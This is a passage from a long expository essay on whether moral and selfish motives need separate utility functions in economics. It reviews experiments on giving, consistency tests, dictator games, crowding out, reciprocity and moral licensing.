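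This result depends on how homo moralis thinks about chance. Homo moralis could ask which *probability* of phoning would be best if both neighbours adopted it, instead of comparing two phone calls with none. Newcomers could then no longer do better, but a majority of this type would phone about 93% of the time, as would a majority of altruists. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) prove in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* that, in general, anything a majority of this more sophisticated homo moralis might do in equilibrium is also an equilibrium for altruists. In their analysis, homo moralis never beats altruists while behaving differently from them.

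Akdeniz and colleagues also found a gap in the original theorem. Alger and Weibull call a type stable if it earns more than newcomers in every equilibrium. When no equilibrium exists, a type passes this test automatically, without any comparison of payoffs. Alger and Weibull had noticed such cases, which they called winning by "walk over", and suggested restricting the types of preference considered if the problem became serious. The 2020 paper also gives a numerical counterexample, in which the majority earns 3.75 and the newcomers about 3.751, but describes it as a minor failure that a similar restriction would repair.

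The 2020 paper's doubts about the evidence are harder to answer. Humans don't seem unusual among animals in how often they deal with genetic relatives, although culture gives them other ways to sort themselves. They also apply moral standards to strangers, where σ should be about zero. And they are better than other animals at working out what others want, but the model assumes that preferences are hidden.

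These criticisms weaken the case that evolution favours Kantian morality over altruism. They don't help the two-utility view much, since the altruist favoured instead also has a single utility function.

### Does a function that fits everything explain anything?

Etzioni's complaint that utility theory can fit any behaviour has recent supporters. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that no observation can refute the claim that people maximize utility, because nobody can observe utility. If someone picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5, a theorist can suppose the person enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Hodgson doesn't call the theory a tautology, since people might not be maximizing anything, but he thinks its apparent successes come from extra assumptions about what people want.

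Isaac says almost the same thing from the other side. He writes that maximization has no empirical content without claims about motives, so economists have to study motives, including moral ones. The objection therefore defeats the bare idea of maximization as an explanation of why people give, but it has less force against a particular function such as Becker's, which makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Besides the prediction about strangers' gifts, Banerjee derives a less obvious one, that rich people may pay for more of a public good than a planner who counted everyone's welfare would choose. This happens because the rich in her basic model have no way to give money directly to the poor.

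The danger is that theorists will explain a failed prediction by inventing a taste to fit it. Minkler's example is a customer who tips at a restaurant without expecting to return. An economist can say the customer has a taste for tipping, but that is true by definition and explains nothing. Isaac suggests a taste for fair exchange instead, because it would also apply when the same customer deals with a plumber or a colleague. He wants a few basic motives that each explain many kinds of behaviour. He points out that this standard applies equally to theorists who add utilities. A "utility of tipping" would also explain nothing.

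Hodgson also argues from altruism. Altruism by definition involves giving something up, and sometimes the loss may outweigh any warm glow. The altruist is then worse off overall, but a utility maximizer never voluntarily accepts less utility. This argument works against anyone who takes utility to be welfare or satisfaction, but not against Isaac, who is willing to treat utility as a record of what people prefer, all things considered, and even to rename the utility function a "balancing function". However, choices then no longer measure welfare, which is the problem illustrated by Sen's bus driver.

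Minkler illustrates this drawback with what he calls a commitment function. Suppose a man has committed himself to buying his neighbour $20 worth of food each week. He sets the $20 aside first, then spends the rest of his income as he likes best. Another man has no such commitment but strongly wants the neighbour to have at least $20 worth of food. The two men make identical choices, and one utility function fits both. But the man with the commitment would buy the food even if he had come to dislike the neighbour and each purchase made him a little less happy.

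### Conflict and regret

According to Minkler, Etzioni and Lutz complain that a single utility function hides the conflict between what people want and what they think is right. Isaac grants that talk of two utilities draws attention to such conflicts but denies that it explains them. People also agonize over whether to take a relaxing holiday or an exciting one, and nobody proposes a separate utility for each. Economists can describe the conflict in words whichever framework they use.

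He is also unpersuaded by the related worry that a single function turns morality into a kind of selfishness. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler had already answered that a desire for somebody else's good doesn't become selfish just because it is my desire. Economists can put selfish and unselfish desires into one function and still tell them apart.

Whether the two standards can be told apart in a single utility function depends on the function. In S + θG they can, because each standard has its own term, so it is easy to see what the resident who helped in the park for two hours gave up by each one. In V, the function that reproduces the fair-share model, the term 0.02·g·exp(−400/s) contains both Smith's gift and his spending on himself, and no part of V is S or G. Someone who knew only V could predict every gift Smith makes, as long as c stayed at 0.02, but couldn't work out how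 well off he is or how much good he thinks he has done, the two judgements that went into his choices.

So Isaac is right that a second function does not help predict choices that are already consistent, but the multiple-utility theorists are also right that it can carry information that a single function leaves out. This information matters if S and G describe something real about Smith, such as the answers he would give if asked how his own life was going and then how the town was doing. If they are only devices for generating his choices, a single function leaves out nothing of value.

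Regret is a harder case for both sides. If Clara has friends in two hospitals and only one free evening, she may feel that she owes an apology to the friend she doesn't visit, even if she is sure that she chose correctly. A single function ranks one visit above the other but doesn't represent her feeling that she owes an apology. Splitting the function into pleasure and morality doesn't help either, because both friends' claims on her are moral.

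Two utility functions may be more useful when Clara goes to the cinema while believing that she ought to be at a hospital. White (2006), in *Multiple utilities and weakness of will*, argues from a Kantian point of view that one ranking, limited by moral duties, can handle the complexities of ordinary ethical choice, and that multiple utilities are necessary only to explain why people sometimes fail to make the decision they should. On this view, a second function is needed to explain Clara's choice when her will gives way, but not when she weighs her duty and acts on it. The division would then resemble Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doers more than Margolis's two selves, which both influence every decision Smith makes about what to do with a dollar.

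## Can choices show that there are two functions?

A single utility function can describe the choices of anyone who resolves conflicts between self-interest and morality consistently. Choices can therefore be evidence of a second function only if they are inconsistent, and economists have a precise test for inconsistency.

### Testing generosity for consistency

The test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If someone chooses option A when they could have afforded option B, A is "directly revealed preferred" to B. If they also chose B when they could have afforded C, A is indirectly revealed preferred to C, and such chains can be any length. People satisfy GARP if, whenever A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, they never choose B when A would have cost less. When prices are fixed, choices satisfy GARP exactly when a well-behaved utility function could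 have produced them.

Suppose Clara has 60 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. In one decision, a token is worth 1 point if she keeps it and 2 points if she passes it on. She keeps them all, so she gets 60 points and the stranger gets 0, although they could have had 40 each. In another decision, a token is worth 2 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she passes it on. This time she chooses 40 points each, although she could have had 90 and left the stranger 15. Since 90 and 15 is more for both of them than 60 and 0, no utility function that rises with both people's points can fit the two choices. One of Etzioni's "moral wrestlers" might choose like this, if she acted selfishly the first time and fairly the second.

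Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 volunteers from economics courses real decisions of this kind, including Clara's two. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, with 40 to 100 tokens in each. A token was worth 1 to 4 points, and a point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and carried it out, with another student as the anonymous recipient.

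Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP or either of two related axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP. Andreoni and Miller measured how serious the other students' violations were by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them, and only three students needed a cut of more than 5%. By this standard, over 98% of the students chose as if they were maximizing a utility function.

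The test was hard to pass by luck. In simulations, 78% of people choosing at random failed on the 8 decisions, and 95% failed on the 11. When Andreoni and Miller built imaginary students by mixing the real students' answers, 76% and 86% failed. So similarity between the students' choices doesn't explain why individual students were consistent.

The students differed a great deal. Forty always kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The other 57% matched none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each student to the nearest pattern, about 47% were selfish or nearly so, 30% leaned towards equality and 22% towards the largest total.

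These results are some evidence against Etzioni's idea that the struggle between pleasure and morality makes people worse at pursuing either, at least when only a few dollars are at stake. They don't count against Margolis's model, in which someone with two selves and a changing weight can still choose consistently. For example, with the functions from the earlier example and a token in place of a dollar, Smith would consistently keep about 53 of Clara's 60 tokens when passing them on doubles their value to the stranger, and about 59 when it doesn't.

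Passing the test also doesn't show how a person reached their choices. A student who always split the points equally may have liked equality, or may have wanted the money but always given priority to a G that favours equality. Isaac points out that rigid habits can also produce consistent choices.

In the last session of the experiment, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person would get and let 34 students decide how much a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Eight students sometimes chose less than 10 cents, mostly when the other person had far more tokens. They gave up money to make the other person poorer. That choice is worse by S, and better by G only if they thought equality was worth the loss. Even after dropping the assumption that people want more money, Andreoni and Miller could fit only four of the eight with a utility function of the usual shape.

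They also kept the setting the same and changed only the tokens and their values. They expected that anonymity or the wording of a decision could shift people's preferences, so the results don't show that one function would fit the same student in the laboratory, at home and at the ballot box.

### Inconsistent for a reason

Some people fail consistency tests even though they choose deliberately. Sen's example is a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, because taking the largest is rude. From a large, a medium and a small slice, the guest takes the medium one. If somebody else has already taken the large slice, the guest takes the small one. An observer who records only sizes sees the guest choose medium over small, then small over medium.

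The guest has violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA requires someone who chooses an option from a menu (a set of available options) to still choose it if other options are removed. People who choose one option from each menu satisfy IIA if and only if a single ranking fits all their choices.

Isaac blames the observer for this failure. If the observer also notes whether each slice is the largest on the plate, the guest's choices fit one utility function, which ranks the largest slice last and the rest by size. So a violation of IIA need not mean that someone has two utility functions, or even that morality is involved. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, repeat a well-known example about a restaurant customer who prefers chicken to steak but orders the steak when frog's legs are also available. One explanation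 is that frog's legs on the menu are a clue to the quality of the other dishes.

But an observer who can add anything to the description of an option can make any choices look consistent. "The largest slice on the plate" is a reasonable addition only because we already know about table manners. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that observers need such outside information to judge whether someone's choices are consistent.

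They also describe a rule that a two-utility theorist might well adopt. Someone acts as morally as possible unless that would leave them too badly off, and then they do whatever is best for themselves. Take the resident from the first section, who could stay at home (10 on S and 0 on G), help in the park for two hours (7 and 4) or help all day (2 and 8). Suppose the resident won't accept less than 5 on S. Helping all day is best by G but scores only 2 on S, so the resident chooses by S instead and stays at home. Now suppose the organizers cancel the all-day shift, which the resident wasn't going to work anyway. The best remaining option by G is helping for two hours, which scores 7 on S, so the resident now helps for two hours instead of staying at home.

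No ranking of the three options fits this behaviour, because staying at home would have to rank both above and below helping for two hours. A defender of the single function can add "while an all-day shift is available" to the description of staying at home. But the obvious explanation for why the shift's availability matters is that the most moral option requires too great a sacrifice from the resident, and that explanation uses S and G again.

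Kalai and colleagues also describe a "twin" of this rule, in which the resident follows G if some option scores at least 5 *on G* and otherwise follows S. This resident helps all day if possible and otherwise stays at home. These choices all fit a single ranking, with helping all day first, staying at home second and helping for two hours last. Both residents use two standards, but only the first resident's choices show this.

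### Choosing what to choose from

People also choose between menus, as when they pick a restaurant before they pick a meal. Someone with one stable ranking judges a menu by the best thing on it, so an extra option can never make a menu worse. If people pay to have fewer options, something besides that ranking must matter to them.

Thaler and Shefrin's planner-doer model explains why people might do this. The far-sighted planner can restrain a short-sighted doer by willpower, for example by making overspending feel bad, but this spoils some of the enjoyment. It can also take away the doer's options in advance, perhaps by putting money into an account that nobody can touch until December. A person with no inner conflict would see no point in such an account unless it paid more interest. People who open one anyway show that they have two standards, though these aren't S and G.

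Dillenberger and Sadowski's *Ashamed to be Selfish* (2012) applies similar reasoning to morality. In their model, a person first chooses a menu of ways to divide money with someone else, and later chooses a division from that menu. The other person learns only about the later choice. The person choosing feels ashamed if they choose selfishly when the menu includes a fairer division.

Suppose Clara can choose between two menus. The first contains only one division, $10 for her and nothing for another person. The second contains that division and also $5 each. If she were purely selfish, she wouldn't care which menu she got, and if she were an altruist, she would like the second at least as much as the first. If she strictly prefers the first, the even split must make the second menu worse for her just by being available. In the model, this reveals that she considers the even split fairer than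 keeping everything. Her choices between menus that each contain only one division reveal her selfish ranking, because nobody can feel ashamed of taking the only option. Menu choices can therefore reveal both a person's selfish ranking and her moral ranking, even if she never gives any money away.

This assumes that Clara avoids the second menu out of shame. She might instead avoid it because she knows she is soft-hearted and fears she will give away money she would rather keep. She would choose the same menu, but the ranking revealed by her choice would describe a temptation to give.

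### Paying to avoid a decision

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people avoid such menus. They used the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with an anonymous receiver who has to accept the result. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10. Before the receivers knew about the game, the experimenters then unexpectedly offered the dictators $9 to leave, in which case the receivers would get nothing and never hear about the game.

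Eleven of the 40 dictators (28%) took the $9. In a repeat of the experiment, 9 of 21 did (43%). Across the two studies, 43 dictators had decided to give something, and 17 of them abandoned their gifts and left.

Dana and colleagues considered three other explanations. Dictators might have left to escape responsibility for the receiver, to have fewer options, or to please the experimenters. To rule these out, the second study included a private version of the game, in which receivers would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment for earlier tasks. Dictators had the same three reasons to leave this version, but only 1 of 24 did. The private version differed in that staying didn't expose dictators to anybody's expectations.

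The exits are strong evidence for a motive that the usual models leave out. A selfish dictator should keep all $10. A dictator with any concern for the receiver would do better to keep $9 and give away $1 than to leave with $9. A utility function that depends only on the two payoffs, and values both, therefore can't explain the exits.

Margolis's model can't explain the exits either, at least if G depends only on how much money people end up with. S-Smith finds keeping $9 and giving $1 as good as leaving, and G-Smith finds it better, so Smith would never leave, whatever his W. The exits are inconsistent with any allocation rule that never picks an option when another is at least as good by both standards and better by one. People who leave are responding to something besides S and G, so the exits don't support the idea that people have exactly those two functions.

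Dana and colleagues suggest adding the receiver's expectations to an ordinary utility function. If the dictator gives m dollars out of 10 and thinks the receiver expects μ, the dictator's utility is

10 − m − α·|μ − m|

where α measures how much the dictator minds giving a different amount from the one expected. Suppose μ is $5. A dictator with an α of 0.5 keeps everything and has a utility of 7.5. One with an α of 2 gives $5 and has a utility of 5. Both prefer to leave, because the receiver then expects nothing and the dictator's utility is 9. So the formula explains why generous and selfish dictators both took the $9. It is also a single utility function.

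Some dictators seemed to care about the receiver. In the private game, 13 out of 24 decided to give something, although the receivers expected nothing, and none of the 13 chose to leave with $9 when they had the option. The dictators who left differ from people with a strong G. They may well have had a moral standard, but they paid a dollar to avoid having to meet it.

Other studies found similar behaviour. Dana and colleagues recount a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner, in which a caller who sounded African American told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews several dictator games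 in which people's choices depended on what other options they had. In one, by John List, the dictator started with $10 and the receiver with $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something. When List also allowed dictators to *take* a dollar from the receiver, only 20% took it, but giving nothing became the most common choice. As with the cake, leaving things as they are looks better when it is no longer the greediest option.

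### How many rankings would fit any choices?

If one ranking doesn't fit someone's choices, a theorist can try two. Kalai and colleagues counted a set of rankings as an explanation if each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them, with no restriction on which ranking the person uses for which menu. They proved that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options.

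The proof starts with any option that the person doesn't choose when everything is available, which we can call the runner-up. Each of the other options gets a ranking with that option first and the runner-up second. Whenever the person chooses one of those other options, the ranking that starts with it explains the choice. Whenever the person chooses the runner-up, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and a ranking that starts with a missing option explains the choice.

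Two rankings are therefore always enough for the three options in the park. There are 24 patterns of choice, because the resident can choose any of the three options from the full menu and either option from each of the three pairs. Only 6 of the patterns fit a single ranking, but all 24 fit two. So a theorist who claims that residents have two rankings, without specifying when they use each one, rules out none of these patterns.

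Nor do the choices reveal which two rankings a person has. The resident who follows G unless it costs too much never helps all day. Using that option as the runner-up gives these two rankings:

- staying at home, helping all day, helping for two hours
- helping for two hours, helping all day, staying at home

They fit everything this resident does, but so do the resident's actual S and G, which are both different from them. So even when someone's choices prove that one ranking isn't enough, they may not show what the person's actual rankings are.

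Having more options makes the claim easier to test. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero, so two rankings can explain hardly any of them. For example, explaining why Sen's polite guest habitually takes the second-largest of N slices of cake requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is two for three or four slices and three for five. But counting rankings is a poor way to count motives here, because the guest cares about the same two things, cake and manners, however many slices there are.

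A model that allows an unlimited number of rankings can be testable if the rule for using them changes. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, call Kalai and colleagues' model non-testable because it fits all choices. In their own model, all of a person's selves vote on every menu, and an option is acceptable if more than a fixed share of them support it. They prove that choices fit this model exactly when every option that is acceptable on one menu is also acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. The resident who stays at home until the organizers cancel the all-day shift breaks this condition. But the condition is the same whether an option needs one vote or a majority, so choices that meet it don't show how much support was needed.

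Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even with a completely specified rule for combining the selves' preferences, a model typically has no testable implications unless the theorist also limits the number of selves. Each extra self allows the model to explain more violations of IIA, and the number of violations it is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of selves.

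This can happen in the park example. Suppose a self has more influence when it has more at stake. On each menu, we multiply each self's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest scores there, then add up the weighted scores for each option. The first column of results uses only S and G. The second adds a self that hates getting muddy and scores staying at home 7, helping for two hours 5 and helping all day 0.

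| Options available | Choice with S and G | Choice with the third self |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Two hours (88, against 80 for each of the others) | Home (129, against 123 for two hours and 80 for all day) |
| Home or two hours | Two hours (37 to 30) | Two hours (47 to 44) |
| Home or all day | Tie (80 each) | Home (129 to 80) |
| Two hours or all day | Two hours (51 to 42) | Two hours (76 to 42) |

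With S and G alone, the rule predicts that the resident will help for two hours when all three options are available. If the resident stays at home, the rule with those two selves is refuted. But the theorist can add the third self, and the same rule then predicts every choice made by the resident who follows G unless doing so requires too great a sacrifice. Since that resident has only two standards and doesn't mind mud, the choices can't show that the theorist has the wrong rule and one self too many.

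Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) build on Ambrus and Rozen's work in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*. They note that adding up any number of scores with fixed weights never violates IIA. Violations become possible when the weights, or the scores themselves, depend on what else is available. If two-utility theorists use the fixed-weight rule, S + θG, choices can refute it, but a single utility function will fit any choices that the rule fits. If they let the weights depend on the menu, their model can fit choices that no single utility function fits, but they can also rescue it from almost any failure by adding another self.

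A two-function model is therefore testable only if the theorist fixes the rule in advance and sticks to two functions. This gives Etzioni a better reason than parsimony for stopping at two. It also helps to measure S and G separately, since with only three options almost any behaviour will fit some pair of rankings. The organizers in the park could ask residents beforehand to score each option for themselves and for the town, and to say how low a score for themselves they would accept. Using the rule of following G unless S falls too low, the organizers could then predict which of the people planning to stay at home will turn up if the all-day shift is cancelled. Nobody with a single ranking of the three options would change their plans because of the cancellation.

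## Is the weight fixed, moved by past giving, or set by context?

Fixing the allocation rule in advance includes specifying whether and how the weight between S and G changes. The weight could be constant or, as Margolis thought, rise with what the person has already given. It could also depend on the situation, for example on local norms or what other people are doing.

These views predict different things when a person's income rises, when others give more, when the person has just given, and when only the description of the situation changes. The table gives the predictions for a donor deciding how much to give to a large charity or other public good.

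| | Income rises | Others give more | The person has just given | Only the description changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, caring only about results | Gives away nearly the whole raise, if the need is as great as ever | Gives less, if the need falls | No change | No change |
| Margolis's moving weight | Gives a larger share of income | Gives slightly less, or gives to something else | Gives less | No change |
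| Norms | Follows the norm for that income | Follows the norm | Follows the norm | Changes if the norm does |
| Reciprocity | Gives more, but not much more than others do | Gives more | No change | Changes if expectations about others do |

The column about past giving should be read with remaining money held equal, because anyone who has just given $5 also has $5 less. Suppose Smith has $100 left, either because he began with $100 and has given nothing or because he began with $105 and has just given $5. With a fixed weight of 1.815, he then gives $9.25 in either case. Under Margolis's rule, with the functions from the earlier example, he gives $9.25 if he hasn't given before and $5.51 if he has.

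The norms row says very little until somebody measures the norm, and then it can say a good deal.

### When others give more

Economists say that a contribution from the government or other donors "crowds out" private gifts if people respond by giving less. In the cleanest test, the experimenter taxes donors and gives the money to the cause they already support. Donors with only goods altruism should cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax.

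Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tried this with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens to keep or contribute. If each student contributed three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and nobody could earn more by changing only their own contribution. If each contributed six, each earned 109 cents. The students played 20 rounds, with new partners every four rounds. Some faced the same payoffs but had to contribute at least two tokens, which Andreoni treated as a tax.

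Untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average and taxed students 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so students offset 71.5% of it. In the last round with each set of partners, they offset 84%.

The tax set a minimum contribution of two tokens, which explains part of the gap. About 16% of the untaxed students' choices were zero or one token, and raising those to two would lift the untaxed average by about 0.25. But taxed students also contributed four or more tokens 39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed students, and the minimum can't explain that difference.

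Andreoni thought the results were broadly consistent with people enjoying the act of giving, and listed Margolis's model among those similar to his own. He also suggested a more specific explanation, that generous students had less to fear from free riders because the tax guaranteed that their partners would put in at least two tokens. Neither the warm-glow formula nor Margolis's 1982 equation includes this response to what other people do.

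The 71.5% figure has not been constant across experiments. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. Chan, Godby and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two tax levels and changed the groups every round. They could reject complete crowding out in only one of three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design.

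Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, suggest why the estimates might vary so much. If donors have both a concern for results and a warm glow, the amount of crowding out should depend on how much the cause already has. Donors respond mostly to need when a child has almost no books, because the next one matters a lot. Once the child has plenty, they give mostly out of a wish to have given something. A single measurement therefore can't show how strong either motive is. An estimate of 80% could come from someone whose concern for results is 27 times as strong as their warm glow, someone with equal amounts of both, or someone with only a warm glow.

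They tested this with 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student was the only possible private donor to a particular child whose home had just burned and whom the American Red Cross was helping. A foundation gave a fixed amount for books, and the student could add any part of $40 or $46. Each student made six such decisions, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random. The average gift was $20.82.

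The table shows how the students responded when the foundation gave little and when it gave a lot. It uses the estimates that allow for students who gave everything or nothing.

| Foundation's gift | Share of an extra dollar of income given | Cut in gift when the foundation adds a dollar | Crowding out when a tax on the student pays for the extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 32 cents | 64 cents | 97% |
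| $28 | 36 cents | 42 cents | 82% |

This directly tests the constraint from the first section, under which the two middle columns add up to 100% for a donor with only goods altruism. They add up to 96% when the child has few books, which is very close to pure goods altruism, and to 78% when the child has many, which is a clear departure from it. The fall in crowding out is not overwhelming evidence by itself (p = 0.07), but the fall in the third column is stronger evidence (p = 0.013).

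The students also differed from each other in their motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues classified 37 of the 85 as caring only about the child's books, 8 as motivated only by warm glow and 33 as having both motives. The other seven gave too uniformly to classify. Most of the 33 with both motives cared more about the books.

So participation altruism exists, but in this setting it was the weaker of Margolis's two kinds for most people. That doesn't rule out his model, because his G' would also change less and less as the number of books grew, and his donor would then respond less to the foundation. The experiment can't distinguish a changing weight from a constant warm glow, because both stop donors from treating someone else's gift as their own.

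The setting probably also exaggerates how much ordinary donors notice the effect of their gifts. One student's $20 could double or triple what a child received, but it would make almost no difference to the Red Cross's budget. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that, for the average student, only warm glow would matter at the margin once others had given about $62.

For giving outside the laboratory, Andreoni cites older estimates that government grants crowd out only 5% to 28% of private gifts. A later study of more than 8,000 charities, Andreoni and Payne's *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, puts the figure at about 72%, mainly because charities cut back on fundraising after receiving a grant, so fewer donors are asked to give. Such estimates, whether high or low, are weak evidence about donors' motives.

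### Owing only what others give

In the models in the last section, people either ignore others' gifts or give less because of them. Robert Sugden thought that people often give more because others give. In *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984), he proposed that they pursue their own interests subject to a moral rule against free riding on those who contribute.

The rule starts from the amount you would most like everyone in your group, including yourself, to contribute. If all the others contribute at least that much, you must too. If some contribute less, you need only match the lowest contributor, although you may still give more if it benefits you.

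The neighbours who share a path each work 5 hours on it if they are selfish, but both would be best off if each worked 10. Under Sugden's rule, each matches the other's hours anywhere between 5 and 10, so if one goes from 6 hours to 8, the other does too. Homo moralis with κ at one half works 7.5 hours whatever the other does.

Any equal split between 5 and 10 hours is therefore stable, and the rule doesn't determine which one occurs. Neighbours with the same morals can end up with a well-kept path or a neglected one, depending on who starts. Sugden counted this in the theory's favour, since voluntary groups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

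Sugden also contrasted his theory with Margolis's. Suppose everyone in an office has put £5 towards the Christmas party, and then the others put in more. Sugden's reciprocator feels obliged to add something. Margolis's G-Smith sees that the party now needs his money less, and sends some of it to another cause.

The other difference is in which causes people support. If G-Smith wants to do the most good with a limited sum, he should usually give it all to one cause, which Sugden thought would be something like famine relief for most people. It is hard to see why he would pay for his own children's playgroup. A reciprocator pays for it because he benefits from it and the other parents pay. Margolis can reply that G measures the good of whatever group a person identifies with, which might be the playgroup, but he then needs to specify which group that will be.

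The evidence on matching is mixed. According to Luccasen and Turocy (2020), about a quarter of people in standard public-goods games roughly match the average contribution of the others. They tested such people in games where matching sometimes left everyone worse off, and most stopped matching in those cases. That suggests they were following a sensible social norm rather than copying blindly. But Ashley, Ball and Eckel (*Motives for Giving*) reanalysed two classic public-goods experiments and found little support for reciprocity, altruism or warm glow. A dislike of inequality fitted the data best.

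Sugden's theory of reciprocity also can't explain all giving. It accounts better for contributions to a playgroup than for donations to the Red Cross. The students who bought books for a child after a fire got nothing from the books, and nobody else could share the cost with them. They owed nothing under Sugden's rule but still gave about half of their money.

### When a gift does more good

All the altruistic theories predict that people will give more when a gift does more good. This is hard to test in an ordinary public-goods game because raising the value of the public good also raises the contributor's own return. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated the two effects. They gave each of 32 students 25 tokens in each of ten decisions, without telling them what the others had done. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they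 contributed paid them 2 or 4 cents and paid every other member of their group, which had two or four people, between 2 and 12 cents.

In pairs where contributing a token cost the student 1 cent, the average contribution was 6.7 tokens when the other person got 2 cents and 14.5 when the other person got 12. In between, the average dipped from 12.4 tokens at 4 cents to 11.7 at 6 cents. When the other person got 6 cents, raising the student's cost from 1 cent to 3 cut the average contribution from 11.7 tokens to 7.7.

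A pure warm glow can't explain why the benefit to others mattered. Goeree and colleagues found that a model with concern for others fitted better than one with a warm glow, and that adding a warm glow to the better model made no significant difference. On average, the students were willing to give up about 10 cents so that another person would get a dollar. Estimates for individual students ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45. A negative estimate means the student would pay to make others poorer, but almost none of the negative estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero.

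The most interesting result for Margolis's model is that so many students gave some but not all of their tokens. Every token had the same cost and benefit, so someone with a fixed weight should contribute all 25 or none. Goeree and colleagues explain the in-between choices partly as random error, but Margolis's first rule also predicts them, because each token given makes the next one harder to justify.

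A follow-up with 12 students also fits the rule. Doubling their tokens barely changed the percentage they contributed. Margolis predicts that richer people give a larger share, but only because an extra dollar matters less to them, and a few extra dimes hardly make a student richer. If G' and S' stay the same, W and the share that goes to the group must also stay the same.

All this assumes that the students kept a separate account for the experiment. The 25 tokens were worth $1.25 at most, which would hardly move the participation ratio if it covered everything a student spends in a year. W would then be practically fixed, and the student should again give all or nothing. Margolis's model can't predict giving even in this simple game without a rule for the period and activities over which Smith adds up his gifts.

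Other kinds of utility function also produce in-between gifts. In the one that best fit the averages in this experiment, people are less eager to help others who are already doing well. It also fits the finding that students gave more when 6 cents went to one person than when 2 cents went to each of three (7.7 tokens against 4.9, with the cost at 3 cents). If G were just the sum of other people's money, the two cases would be equivalent.

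### After a good deed

Psychologists have studied an idea similar to Margolis's first rule under the name "moral licensing", the claim that a good deed makes people feel free to behave less well afterwards.

In an experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin (2009), students wrote a short story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words. They could then pledge up to $10 to a charity. Those who used flattering words pledged $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

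The study had only 46 participants. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues published three attempts to replicate this line of work, the largest with 940 people, and none found the licensing effect.

The wider literature at first seemed to offer stronger evidence. A meta-analysis of 91 studies by Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which means that a person who had done a good deed would behave less well than one who hadn't about 59% of the time. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways, one of which reduced the effect to about 0.18 and the other to zero.

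The most useful recent analysis for this question is *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), by Amanda Rotella and colleagues, which covers more than 100 experiments. The licensing effect was around 0.6 standard deviations when somebody could observe the participants' good deed. When nobody could, it was a little over 0.1, and the evidence that it existed was weak.

This pattern fits poorly with Margolis's model, in which Smith privately keeps track of his giving, so an unobserved gift should raise W just as much as an observed one. A concern for reputation seems to explain it better, since people who have already shown others that they are decent may feel less need to show it again.

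Most of these experiments don't test Margolis's rule, so this evidence doesn't refute it. The rule is about the share of a person's resources that has gone to the group, and writing a flattering story about yourself uses none of those resources. On a strict reading of the rule, W shouldn't have changed in Sachdeva's experiment, so Margolis would predict the failed replications. Studies of licensing also often measure a different kind of behaviour from the original good deed, such as cheating after buying something environmentally friendly. A fair test has to vary how much people actually give and then measure their later giving.

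Some people might also react in the opposite way, since Etzioni's view allows one good deed to strengthen a commitment. If half the participants react this way while the other half relax, the average will show no effect. Only a study that follows the same people over several decisions could detect both reactions.

In three tests in 2004, Margolis looked for the rule in archived data on real contributions from two prominent series of public-goods experiments. He described the findings as "three novel regularities" and tied them to his Darwinian argument about which rules for social choice would survive.

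Margolis's tests deserve some weight, since public-goods games involve actual sacrifices and he didn't design the experiments to suit his theory. But working on old data lets a theorist choose which patterns to look for, and the "cognitive complication" in each test adds to that freedom. The evidence would be stronger if the same three patterns were predicted in advance and then found in new data. Ashley and colleagues also reanalysed old public-goods data but found inequality aversion, which shows how much the conclusion depends on what one looks for.

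### The name of the game

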